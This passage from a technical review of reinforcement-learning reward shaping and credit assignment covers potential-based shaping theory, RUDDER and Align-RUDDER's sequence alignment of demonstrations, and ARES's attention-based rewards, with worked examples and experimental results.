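| False: 1 for the worthless state | about 60 |
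| False: 0.0012 for the worthless state | 40 |

All four agents end up with the same policy, but the false potential makes learning about fifteen times slower. Making the potential roughly 800 times smaller removes only a third of the delay. Until real rewards have raised the estimate for the good action, even a tiny false value gives the bad action the highest estimate, and the agent takes that action 95% of the time. This may be why SECRET's potentials can do harm even though they are small next to the reward for a prize.

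In a maze, the delays can compound. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of making any particular move that it does not currently favour. If false potentials draw it away from the right route at two squares in a row, it gets past both on about one attempt in 1,600. The delay depends on where the errors are, and a false potential on a square along the right route may cause no delay.

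Estimates that are too low can be worse than ones that are too high. An agent soon visits a state whose value it overestimates and corrects the estimate, but it may avoid a state whose value it underestimates. Wiewiora notes that the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task if its starting values are below the true ones, but grows only polynomially if they are high and the environment has no randomness. For a reward model, this suggests that failing to credit a switch press could matter more than crediting an irrelevant move; the example has both errors, one on each action.

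### Slow learning with a perfect potential

The ideal potential is V*, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With Φ = V*, the expected reward, including shaping, is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others, so the agent only has to look one move ahead. Even this potential can fail in practice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested it with a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its starting estimates were 0, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not found the best route after 100,000 moves.

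Wiewiora's result helps explain this. An agent with V* as its potential and starting estimates of 1 behaves like an unshaped agent whose starting estimates are all too high by 1. Moving into the goal ends the episode, so the agent gets only the actual reward of 1 there, which is less than it expects from moving around nearby. With starting estimates of −1, almost any move far from the goal turns out better than expected, so the agent repeats whichever moves it tried first.

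Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. If the ordinary reward per move is r and the starting estimates are Q₀, the constant is

b/(γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, b is 0.05 and the constant is −1, which cancels the starting estimate. A second set of grid experiments, where only reaching the goal earned a reward, tested several values of b with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting estimate, only the matching value of b led to the best policy within 250,000 moves.

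The constant b also mattered for deep Q-networks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with b above zero hardly learned at all. This is probably because a positive b makes the potentials strongly negative, so ending the episode raises the potential to zero and gives the agent a large bonus for dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents succeeded reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. Adding a constant changes neither the best policy nor the order of the states by potential, but in these tasks it determined whether the agents learned.

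A slowdown can therefore have causes other than a bad reward model. In a comparison with only a vanilla agent, a mismatch between the potential and the starting estimates could also explain why the shaped agent learns more slowly. SECRET's slower agents used the same algorithm as its faster ones but different source data, so the data is still the natural explanation there.

### Where the guarantee fails

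The most common mistake is to give end states a nonzero potential. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one of which earns a reward of 100 and the other nothing. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state with zero potential are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent then prefers the end state that earns nothing. This happens because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer disappears, and it depends on what the agent did.

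The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time. In SECRET's maze, this would apply to the square where the agent stands after its fiftieth move, but the same square can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The zero can still mislead an agent early in training. When Müller and Kudenko penalized the agent 1 point per move, the matching constant made all potentials strongly negative, so the jump to zero when time ran out gave a large bonus. Some agents got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out, although in theory the goal was still the best option.

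When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers the true value of each action by its own potential, Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. To recover the best action, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Beck, Rajasekharan and Tran (2022), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Differing Action Spaces via Q-Network Representations*, used such a potential but let the agent act directly on the shaped values, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy did not cover their agents.

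If a potential changes during training, the shaping rewards cancel only if the program subtracts the same value when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent entered. Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 1, and an update to the reward model then lowers that potential to 0.2. If the program subtracts 0.2 when the agent leaves, the agent keeps 0.8 of extra reward. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that subtracting the original value keeps the best policy the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

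Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during learning, because the potential then does more than set the agent's initial estimates. Estimates that the agent learned under the old potential may be far too high or too low under the new one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes as unresolved the relationship between how fast a shaping reward changes and how stably the agent learns. SECRET avoids the problem by computing its potentials once, before the agent starts learning.

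### Neural networks and hidden states

For agents with neural networks, the shaping terms still cancel when summed along an episode, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But these agents aren't guaranteed to find the best policy even without shaping. A network also can't simply start from Q₀ + Φ, because each update changes its estimates for many states at once, including ones the agent has never visited. The effects of a bad potential may then not fade as predictably as 0.9ⁿ.

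Good potentials don't reliably help such agents either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used the known exact solution to a trading game as the potential for PPO, the algorithm SECRET used in DMLab. It compared five matched pairs of agents, with one agent in each pair trained with the shaping reward and the other without it. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in only three of the five pairs. Shaping also increased the spread of the rewards from step to step by about 75%, which may have made them harder to learn from.

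Beck and colleagues built their potential from ten recorded episodes of a trained source agent. They weighted the source agent's value estimates by how similar each recorded step was to the new agent's situation. On a pendulum task with a restricted range of forces, two kinds of neural agent did about as well with the shaping reward as without it. On a task with a two-jointed arm, a deep Q-network learned faster on average, but the results varied widely and performance fluctuated sharply later in training. Using ten episodes did no clear harm, but the source agent's network had learned from many more, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on only ten would perform.

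A poor shaping reward can also keep an agent from finding the best policy during training. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents safe while they learn, tested an automatically generated potential. With one learning algorithm, the agents settled on a policy that was not the best. With another, learning collapsed to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. The best policy was presumably unchanged in both cases, so an agent with limited training time can fail a task that it would solve with unlimited time.

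A different difficulty arises in DMLab, where SECRET's potential depends on details that the agent's view does not show directly. The sum still cancels, because that only requires one number for each moment of the episode. But the same view can come with different bonuses, which look like noise to the agent. Wiewiora's equivalence fails here too, because an agent cannot hold separate starting estimates for situations it cannot tell apart.

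### States that the data never reached

States that SECRET's target episodes missed have zero potential, so an agent loses Φ(s) when it moves into one from a state s. If it goes back, it recovers γΦ(s), which is almost the whole amount. If it goes on to the prize, its total shaping reward for the episode is the same as for any other route. The missed states start with the same value estimates as in a vanilla agent, but some of the others start higher, so the agent tends to explore the states that the episodes covered first.

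This is useful if the sampled episodes include good routes. If the best route runs through states those episodes missed, the agent reaches it late, just as the agent in the worked example was slow to try the good action. A small target sample with at least one success makes this more likely because it misses more states.

Other learning algorithms would react differently to the same zeros. R-max builds a model of its environment and treats any state it has not visited often enough as extremely valuable. Grześ shows that for R-max, only the potentials of these unfamiliar states affect exploration. If those potentials are all zero, even very informative potentials elsewhere make no difference, so a potential that speeds up Q-learning could be useless to R-max.

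### When a shaping reward should help

Most theory about shaping concerns the best policy. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, instead asked how much faster an agent can learn with an approximate value function Ṽ. They measured its quality by a number β of at least 1, such that in every state

V*(s) ≤ βΨ(s), with Ψ = Ṽ

The closer β can be to 1, the better the approximation. The algorithm uses βṼ as a ceiling on the agent's value estimates and scales its exploration bonus by Ṽ. It does not add Ṽ to the reward, so the results apply to SECRET only by analogy.

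The ceiling lets the agent rule out actions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.8, and another action earns nothing and leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.3. If β is 1.5, the second action can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the agent soon stops taking it. If β is 3, the ceiling is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the agent can't rule the action out this way. The agent also stops exploring any states it could reach only through discarded actions. In a maze with the start in the middle and the goal on the left, a good Ṽ removes the right half from the search.

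Gupta and colleagues proved a limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. The main term in this limit grows in proportion to

Hβ Ṽ_max √(S_eff · A · T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest value of Ṽ, S_eff is the number of states that remain in the search, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. Halving the number of remaining states reduces this term by about 30%. Doubling β doubles it, and it also tends to leave more states in the search.

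The condition on β also implies that the most serious error is a Ṽ of zero in a state that is actually valuable, because then no β is large enough and the guarantee fails. SECRET's potentials have many such zeros when the model misses most switch presses or when the target episodes don't cover part of the maze. A Ṽ that is twice as high as it should be is less serious, since the agent only wastes some effort.

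In simulations, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the true values by random factors to create approximations of different quality. On an open grid, errors made little difference until they were very large. In corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor shaping along those paths slowed the agent considerably. SECRET's maze falls somewhere in between. It has no inner walls, but the agent must reach all three switches before the prize, so errors around a switch could slow it significantly.

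Learned approximations raise the further question of how much data they need. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, start from K recorded episodes and compute an upper and a lower bound on the value of every state. A second agent then uses these bounds to guide its exploration. The largest gap between the bounds shrinks roughly as

√(H⁵/(Kd)) + H³/(Kd)

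where d is the probability that a recorded episode visits the least-visited state. Once K is large, quadrupling the data halves the gap. If the rarest state turns up in one episode in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same gap requires ten times as many episodes. Here too, what matters is how often the data includes rare but important events. The recorded agent does not have to be skilled, and random behaviour is enough if it reaches every state.

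The formula describes how the need for data grows, but it overestimates that need by too much to predict how many episodes are enough. In one set of experiments, episodes had 10 steps with 20 possible states at each. With 6,000 recorded episodes, the first part of the formula comes to at least 18, which would make the bounds useless because no state was worth more than 1, yet the bounds reduced regret. In a separate test, regret fell steadily as K increased, although an agent that could use the recorded episodes directly did better.

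A pair of bounds has an advantage over a single potential when data is scarce. If the recordings contain little data about a state, its bounds are far apart and rule out almost nothing. SECRET gives the agent one number per state, with no indication of whether it is based on five successes or five hundred.

Reboul and Halconruy assume that the recorded episodes come from the same environment the agent later learns in. They suggest that a version for different environments would need an extra term for the distance between source and target. Until someone proves such a result, we can use theory to explain why a poorly trained SECRET model slows an agent down, but we need experiments to find out how many source episodes are enough.

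## Align-RUDDER, which finds key events from two to ten demonstrations

SECRET needed about 5,000 episodes of random play before it credited the right moves reliably. Align-RUDDER, a method for tasks that give a reward only at the end, can work with as few as two episodes. These must be successful demonstrations, and the method assumes that they all follow the same strategy. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) adapts an earlier method, RUDDER, by replacing the part that needed the most data.

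### Moving a late reward to the steps that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed moving a late reward back to the earlier steps that earned it, which they call reward redistribution. They train an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads an episode one step at a time and keeps a running memory, to predict the return of the whole episode. The network updates its prediction after every step, and the change becomes the reward for that step:

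Rₜ₊₁ = g(τₜ) − g(τₜ₋₁)

Here τₜ is the episode up to and including step t, and g is the predicted return, which is set to zero before the first step.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at the end of an episode if it has taken a key and opened a chest. It takes the key on its third step and opens the chest on its fifth. If the network's predictions after the five steps are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. These add up to 0.9, but the episode earned 1, so RUDDER adds the missing 0.1 as a correction at the end. If the same predictions had come from an episode that earned nothing, the correction would have been −0.9.

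With the correction, the rewards in every episode add up to the original return, however bad the predictions are. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the best policy stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast this with potential-based shaping, which uses a fixed potential and leaves the original reward in place. However, with γ = 1, which RUDDER assumes, the redistributed rewards equal the original reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is g. This potential depends on the whole episode so far and drops to zero at the end.

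In the ideal case, each step's reward equals the change in expected return, so after any step the expected sum of later rewards is zero. The agent can then learn an action's value by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on a task where only the first two moves matter. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right pair much faster than agents with potential-based shaping, and its advantage grew with the delay.

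Poor predictions can still slow the agent down. If g hardly changes during an episode, nearly all of the return arrives in the final correction, and the reward is about as delayed as before. If g jumps at irrelevant steps, the agent receives spurious rewards that the correction cancels only at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list these rewards among RUDDER's limitations, along with the extra time needed to train the LSTM.

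They also added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games. Agents with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and slower in the other 20. At the end of training, they scored higher than plain PPO in 29 games and lower in 23. A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) noted that RUDDER did worse in many games even though the best policy should not change, and asked for a closer analysis. The experiment did not vary the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether more episodes would have helped in those games.

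### Why the LSTM needs more than a few demonstrations

RUDDER normally trains its LSTM on the agent's own episodes and stores those with unexpected returns for repeated use. The agent must first find some high returns by itself, which can take far too long in a complex task. Patil and colleagues start from demonstrations instead, which are usually few because they are tedious for people to produce.

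An LSTM generally needs many examples to make good predictions for new sequences. Demonstrations also all have high returns, so a network trained only on them can predict a high return every time without learning which steps matter. The training data must therefore also include random episodes with very low returns, but Patil and colleagues write that an LSTM does not generalise well from these two extremes. The training data would include no examples of partial success, such as an episode in which the agent takes the key but never reaches the chest.

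A related paper, *Modern Hopfield Networks for Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards*, also describes RUDDER's LSTM as often hard to train and needing a lot of data, and uses a different kind of network instead. Align-RUDDER uses no trained predictor of returns.

### From two demonstrations to a reward

Align-RUDDER borrows a technique from biology. Biologists line up the DNA or protein sequences of related organisms to find the parts they share, since these parts often have an important function. Patil and colleagues similarly line up demonstrations to find the events that successful episodes share. The procedure has five steps, which a small invented task can illustrate.

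**Define the events.** The program takes the change in state from each moment to the next and groups similar changes into clusters. Each cluster is one type of event. In the invented task, the agent can go through a door (D), take a key (K) or open a chest (C), and opening the chest earns 1 point at the end of the episode. The two demonstrations are D K D C and K D D C.

Align-RUDDER scores a match between two events of the same type as 1/p, where p is that type's share of all events in the demonstrations. Half of the eight events are doors, a quarter are keys and a quarter are chests. Two matched doors therefore score 2, and two matched keys or chests score 4. Matching different types scores a small negative number, here −1. A gap scores 0.

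**Align the demonstrations.** A standard program from biology, ClustalW, inserts gaps to make the total score as high as possible. Without gaps, the two demonstrations score −1 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 4. With gaps, they score 10:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | D | K | D | – | C |
| Second demonstration | – | K | D | D | C |
| Match score | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
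| Profile score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Another alignment matches both pairs of doors and leaves the keys unmatched, but it scores only 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. If all matches scored the same, the two alignments would tie at three matches each. The keys line up because matches between rare events score higher. With more than two demonstrations, the program adds up the scores for every pair of demonstrations.

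Align-RUDDER builds a **profile** that records how common each event type is in each column compared with its overall frequency. Apart from a scaling constant, the score for an event type is log(q/p), where q is the share of demonstrations with that event in the column and p is the event type's share of all events. Both demonstrations have a key in column 2, and keys make up a quarter of all events. With base-2 logarithms, a key therefore scores log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 there, while a door in column 1 scores log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0. The last row of the table shows these scores.

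**Reward each step.** As the agent acts in a new episode, the program aligns the events so far with the profile and computes their total score, S. The reward is the change in this score times a constant m:

Rₜ₊₁ = m[S(τₜ) − S(τₜ₋₁)]

m = average return of the demonstrations ÷ average final score of the demonstrations

A last reward then makes up the difference from the episode's actual return, G:

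R_final = G − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ₊₁), where t is now the last step

Both demonstrations earned 1 point and have a final score of 5, so m is 0.2. If the agent takes the key, goes through one door and opens the chest, its rewards are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. These add up to 1, so the correction is zero. If it takes the key, goes through two doors and runs out of time, it gets 0.4, 0.2 and 0, followed by a correction of −0.6. The total is zero, as in the original task, but the agent received an immediate reward for taking the key.

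The same event can earn different rewards depending on what came before it. In the failed episode, the first door earned 0.2 and the second earned nothing. Such rewards can look like noise to an agent that observes only its current state, as SECRET's bonuses can in DMLab. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that redistributed rewards may depend on the past.

### Detecting the key and the chest

Patil and colleagues compared alignment directly with the LSTM in a one-dimensional corridor with a key and a chest. Each episode lasts 32 steps, and the agent earns a reward on the last step if it has taken the key and then opened the chest. They trained both models on 2, 5 and 10 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, repeating the experiment ten times. They counted a key event as detected if the model gave that step a higher reward than the episode's average step.

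The detection rate, averaged over the three dataset sizes, was 0.96 for alignment and 0.46 for the LSTM. Alignment was significantly better at every size. The appendix shows the rates for each size only as bars without numbers, so it is unclear how much either model improved between two and ten episodes.

The LSTM's 0.46 is about what chance would give. If a model drew each step's reward at random from a symmetrical distribution, about half of all steps would be above average, so it would detect about half of the key events. The test also measures only something like recall, because it doesn't penalize a model for giving irrelevant steps above-average rewards, although these could distract an agent. The result shows that alignment rarely missed the important steps, but not how many others it rewarded.

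### Four rooms, eight rooms and a portal

Patil and colleagues then tested whether the rewards helped agents learn on two grids, one 12 by 12 with four rooms and one 12 by 24 with eight. The agent has to reach a target in the last room in as few steps as possible, and is rewarded only at the end of the episode. The only way out of the first room is a portal, which can be in any of 20 places. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy that made random moves 20% of the time.

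All agents started with a table of action values based on the demonstrations. They couldn't solve the task by imitation alone, because they also had to find the portal in places that the demonstrations didn't cover. The measure was the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that an agent needed to reach 80% of the demonstrations' average return.

With 2, 5 or 10 demonstrations, Align-RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes in both tasks than ordinary Q-learning, RUDDER with an LSTM, and two methods designed to learn from demonstrations, DQfD and SQIL. The largest p-value at these sizes was about 10⁻⁸. However, some of its advantage over Q-learning may not come from the reward, because Align-RUDDER also used a different rule for updating its values and a learning rate ten times as high.

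The advantage over Q-learning disappeared with 50 or 100 demonstrations. A separate test in the four-room task, averaged over only ten runs, gives the number of episodes that Align-RUDDER needed. It also varied the maximum number of event types that the program could use:

| Maximum event types | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,782 | 2,378 | 7,624 | 18 | 14 |
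| 5 | 4,462 | 1,277 | 7,892 | 19 | 14 |
| 8 to 15 | 985 | 1,417 | 1,372 | 19 | 14 |

With at least eight event types allowed, ten demonstrations were no better than two, but going from 10 to 50 cut the number of episodes needed to reach the 80% threshold from 1,372 to 19. This drop probably comes from imitation rather than better rewards. If each demonstration has the portal in a random position, ten demonstrations cover about 8 of the 20 positions on average, and 50 cover about 18. An agent that imitates 50 demonstrations can therefore handle about 90% of portal positions from the start, enough to reach the threshold almost immediately.

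The demonstrations train the reward model and also give the agent its starting policy, so adding more changes both. The results therefore don't show how much the rewards themselves improve with more data, though they do show that Align-RUDDER's rewards help when demonstrations are scarce.

As with SECRET, too little data seems to have made the agent learn more slowly than it would have without the reward model, though the evidence from the p-values is indirect. At 50 demonstrations, the LSTM version was still far slower than Align-RUDDER in both tasks, while ordinary Q-learning was about as fast as Align-RUDDER. The LSTM version was therefore probably slower than ordinary Q-learning. The LSTM's rewards are the likely cause, because both methods used Q-learning and started from the same kind of table. At 100 demonstrations, the LSTM version had caught up with Align-RUDDER in the four-room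 task (p = 0.73) but not in the eight-room task (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸).

In the comparison with DQfD, p was 1.0 at both 50 and 100 demonstrations, probably because DQfD was faster and the test could detect only an advantage for Align-RUDDER. When demonstrations are plentiful, learning from them directly may be better.

### Ten demonstrations and a diamond

The hardest test was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player first has to collect wood, craft tools and dig for stone and iron, in roughly that order. The agent received a reward only for the diamond. Patil and colleagues had 117 recordings of people attempting the task, 67 of which ended with a diamond. They aligned the ten shortest of those 67.

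Clustering produced 19 event types, which corresponded to changes in the player's inventory, such as gaining a log or a stone pickaxe. The program turned events with high rewards into 31 sub-tasks and trained a separate agent for each. These agents first imitated the relevant parts of the recordings and then practised with PPO. A main agent chose which of them to use.

The system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. This required completing 31 sub-tasks in a row, so it succeeded at each one about 80% of the time on average (0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001). The later sub-tasks were harder to learn because fewer demonstrations included them and the agent could practise them only after completing the earlier ones.

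Patil and colleagues write that the agent learned to mine a diamond from only ten demonstrations. The reward model needed ten, which they used for the alignment, but the whole system used many more. According to the appendix, the agents for the sub-tasks imitated extracts from all the demonstrations. Patil and colleagues also trained a network on the diamond recordings and used it to convert the game's images into a form suitable for clustering.

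The Align-RUDDER researchers knew of no earlier method that had mined a diamond while also learning its own sub-goals. Their 0.1% success rate is now mainly of historical interest, because agents that OpenAI built on a model called VPT collected diamonds in just under 20% of attempts and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI AI builds diamond pickaxe in Minecraft why it matters*. The VPT agents started from a model that had learned to imitate human players, and they received rewards for items along the way, so their higher success rate doesn't show that their method of assigning credit was better.

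### What takes the place of data

Align-RUDDER needs so few episodes because its designers build in knowledge that SECRET has to learn. Some of this knowledge is in the choice of demonstrations, which all succeed, so no data is needed to find out what success looks like. Only a small share of SECRET's 5,000 random episodes would have been successes, so the difference in data is smaller than it seems. But Align-RUDDER requires someone who can already do the task, whereas SECRET can learn from random play.

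The method also assumes that successful episodes share a strategy, so it treats whatever they have in common as important. But a few demonstrations can share an irrelevant event by coincidence. If players pick up a useless flower in half of all successful episodes, two demonstrations will both include it a quarter of the time, while ten will all include it only about once in a thousand times. More demonstrations help filter out such coincidences, as long as they all follow the same strategy.

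Alignment also preserves the order of events, which suits Minecraft, where a player needs a wooden pickaxe before a stone one. In SECRET's maze, the agent can press the three switches in any order. If each switch were a separate event type and two demonstrations pressed them in random orders, an alignment could match only two of the three on average. If all switches counted as the same type, it could match all three. So how events are defined can matter more than having an extra demonstration.

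Patil and colleagues recommend using at most about 20 event types, because with many more, two demonstrations share few events and a good alignment looks no different from a random one. Too few types are also a problem, because important events then end up in the same cluster as unimportant ones. In the four-room task, allowing only two types made learning about six times slower with either two or ten demonstrations. In Minecraft, the inventory provided a small, meaningful set of events that is the same in every randomly generated world. A robot that records only camera images has no such set, so its designers would first need a way to divide the recordings into events.

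Strong assumptions can reduce the need for data even further. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR, which divides an episode's return equally among its steps. IRCR needs no trained reward model, but within an episode the key gets no more credit than an aimless step. To learn that the key matters, an agent must compare many episodes with and without it.

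### When the alignment is wrong

Patil and colleagues expect a poor alignment to slow the agent's learning but not keep it from the solution, because the final correction leaves the best policy unchanged. If the demonstrations have no events in common, the agent gets its whole reward in the correction at the end and gains nothing from the method. If they follow several strategies, the alignment program can group similar demonstrations and align each group separately, but this doesn't help when there are only two demonstrations and they follow different strategies, because grouping requires at least some similar demonstrations.

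According to Align-RUDDER, a bad alignment leads to a smaller speed-up or none at all. This may be too optimistic, because a reward for an irrelevant event, like a false potential, can mislead the agent for many episodes. The agents with only two event types still reached 80% of the demonstrations' return, but they took thousands of episodes. Without printed figures for Q-learning at the same sizes, we can't tell whether they were slower than agents with no redistributed reward.

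The size of the final correction can reveal some bad alignments before they waste much training time. If the profile captures the strategy, a new successful episode should need only a small correction. A large correction suggests that the agent succeeded without the events in the profile. Unlike precision and recall, this check works without knowing which steps mattered. But it needs at least one successful episode that was not used in the alignment, and it would not catch an irrelevant event that occurs in every success.

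## ARES, which builds rewards from small sets of random episodes

ARES, which Holmes and Chi proposed in 2025, can build rewards from a small set of purely random episodes, whereas Align-RUDDER makes up for scarce data with skilled demonstrations. ARES is meant for tasks where the agent learns its return only at the end of each episode. In tests, agents usually did better with rewards built from small random datasets than with this delayed reward, but in some tasks the ARES rewards made no difference or left agents worse off.

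Unlike SECRET, ARES uses the same environment as source and target domain. Its reward model does not have to transfer to new mazes or tasks, which alone should reduce the data it needs.

### Scoring one step at a time

Like SECRET, ARES trains a Transformer with a single attention layer, but the ARES model predicts the return of the whole episode. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. The model makes the prediction at the last step, and that step's row of attention weights determines how much each step contributes.

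To score step t, ARES masks every entry in that row except the one for t, computes the output again, and uses it as the reward for that step. In an episode with a return of 10, three steps might score 4, 3 and 5. These add up to 12 instead of 10 because the layers after the attention are not linear. RUDDER would correct the total with a final reward of −2, but ARES keeps the scores as they are.

ARES stores each score with its state and action. When a new agent acts, ARES looks up the most similar stored pairs, five by default, and bases the reward on their scores. Holmes and Chi call the scores shaped rewards, but they replace the environment's own reward, which the agent never receives in training. The guarantee that comes with potential functions therefore does not apply, and Holmes and Chi acknowledge that ARES has no theoretical guarantee.

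In CliffWalking, one of Holmes and Chi's test tasks, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses points on every move. Holmes and Chi added 100 points for reaching the goal, which makes finishing easier to reward but also gives some episodes a large positive return. A reward model may then give a positive score to a square before the goal. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 each time it bumps into a wall there. With γ = 0.99, doing so forever gives a discounted return of 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so an agent that expects only 40 for finishing would never finish. Holmes and Chi report that methods based on LSTMs had this problem.

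*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also uses attention to redistribute a late reward, but shows that its version is equivalent to potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Eight tasks and two kinds of data

Holmes and Chi tested ARES on three simple tasks and five simulated robots. For each task, they recorded ten datasets of random episodes and ten more from agents that were learning the task. Most of the learning agents' episodes are also far from perfect, because the recordings include early attempts. In the simple tasks, recording stopped once the agent had produced one optimal episode, or five in LunarLander, where it has to land a spacecraft.

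They then trained one new agent on the rewards from each dataset. For the robot tasks they used two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which made 13 combinations of task and algorithm. The vanilla agents received the whole return at the end of the episode. A second set of agents received the original reward at every step, as an upper reference point.

| Task | Random data | Data from learning agents | Random data compared with delayed reward | Result with data from learning agents |
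|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 100 episodes | 99–136 episodes | Better | Strong |
| CartPole | 200 episodes | 316–499 episodes | Better | Strong |
| LunarLander | 1,000 episodes | 219–384 episodes | Similar | Strong |
| Hopper | 2,000 steps | 1 million steps | Better with both algorithms | Strong with both |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | Better with both | Strong with both |
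| Walker2d | 2,000 steps | 1 million steps | Better with SAC, worse with PPO | Strong with both |
| Swimmer | 20,000 steps | 1 million steps | Worse with SAC, similar with PPO | Strong with SAC, weak with PPO |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 steps | 5 million steps | Similar with both | Weak with both |

Agents trained on rewards built from the random datasets did better than agents trained on delayed reward in seven of the 13 combinations, about the same in four and worse in two. Rewards built from the learning agents' data worked well in ten, with results not far below those of agents that saw the original reward. Holmes and Chi plot performance as curves, so the table gives their judgements rather than scores.

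Agents trained on delayed reward are a weak baseline, since in almost every task they improved little or not at all even after a million steps. But ARES also needs very little random data. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, 2,000 steps are only 0.2% of a million-step training run, so even a small improvement would make up for them on the first task.

The two losses show that a learned reward can be worse than none, as with SECRET when it had too little source data. SECRET's agents also received the environment's reward, which could correct their behavior. Agents trained only on ARES's rewards have no such correction, so more training may not bring them closer to the best policy.

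In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, SAC agents did better with the random-data rewards than with delayed reward, but PPO agents did worse. Both used rewards from the same ten random datasets, so how well a given amount of data works depends on the agent as well as on the quality of the reward model.

### Counting returns instead of steps

ARES learns from only one return per episode, however long the episode lasts, so the number of steps in a dataset can be a misleading measure of its size.

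A randomly acting Hopper typically falls over after about 20 steps, which ends the episode, so its 2,000 steps contain roughly 100 episodes, each with one return. Swimmer episodes always last 1,000 steps. Holmes and Chi collected 20,000 steps for Swimmer because 2,000 would have given only two episodes.

Holmes and Chi kept the smaller number for HalfCheetah, but the standard version of this task also runs for 1,000 steps without ending early, so their random datasets probably contained two episodes each. A network can fit two returns without learning which steps earned them. The 5-million-step datasets should have contained about 5,000 episodes and still gave weak results, so more data alone did not solve the problem. The results were weak even though Holmes and Chi had adjusted the lookup specifically for HalfCheetah, using one neighbour instead of five and rounding to whole numbers.

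Short episodes may also make some of these tasks unusually easy for a reward model. In CartPole, the true reward is 1 point for every step before the pole falls. A model that gave every step the same positive score would match this reward exactly, apart from scale. Hopper, Walker2d and the double pendulum also reward the agent for staying upright, though they have other rewards and penalties.

A model could therefore help in these tasks without identifying which actions mattered. Holmes and Chi did not include a constant positive reward as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from credit assignment and how much from rewarding the agent for prolonging the episode. HalfCheetah and Swimmer are harder tests of credit assignment because agents can't end an episode early by falling, and the random data never helped there.

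### Random episodes and learning agents

The robot datasets from learning agents were 50 to 2,500 times as large as the random ones and contained much better behaviour. Holmes and Chi also trained the reward models on them for longer and usually measured similarity between states differently. Any of these differences could have improved the rewards, so comparing the two kinds of data does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

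The effects of dataset size and quality are easiest to tell apart in LunarLander. Its random datasets had 1,000 episodes, while those from learning agents averaged 288. The smaller datasets produced strong results, but the larger random ones did no better than delayed reward. More episodes therefore did not make up for the lack of good landings. In CliffWalking, the two kinds of dataset were about the same size, and both worked.

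The CliffWalking result depends on how the random episodes end. An episode stops only when the agent reaches the goal, so all 100 contain a success. Holmes and Chi also discarded and replaced any episode with a return of −2,000 or less. Random play in SECRET's maze probably succeeds only rarely, so equally unskilled agents can produce data with very different success rates in the two tasks.

Data from a skilled agent can also be inadequate. Holmes and Chi recorded all the robot data from SAC agents, which perform poorly on Swimmer, while PPO agents do well. They suggest this is why the resulting rewards helped PPO agents little on that task. The same data looked strong for SAC agents, presumably because they were compared against a lower standard.

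Holmes and Chi describe ARES as the first method they know of that works entirely from recordings, copes with extreme delays and poor data, and is not limited to tasks with a goal. Contrary to Holmes and Chi's comparison table, SECRET can also learn from random play, but Ferret and colleagues require a certain share of its episodes to be successful. ARES only needs returns that vary in an informative way, even if no episode succeeds outright.

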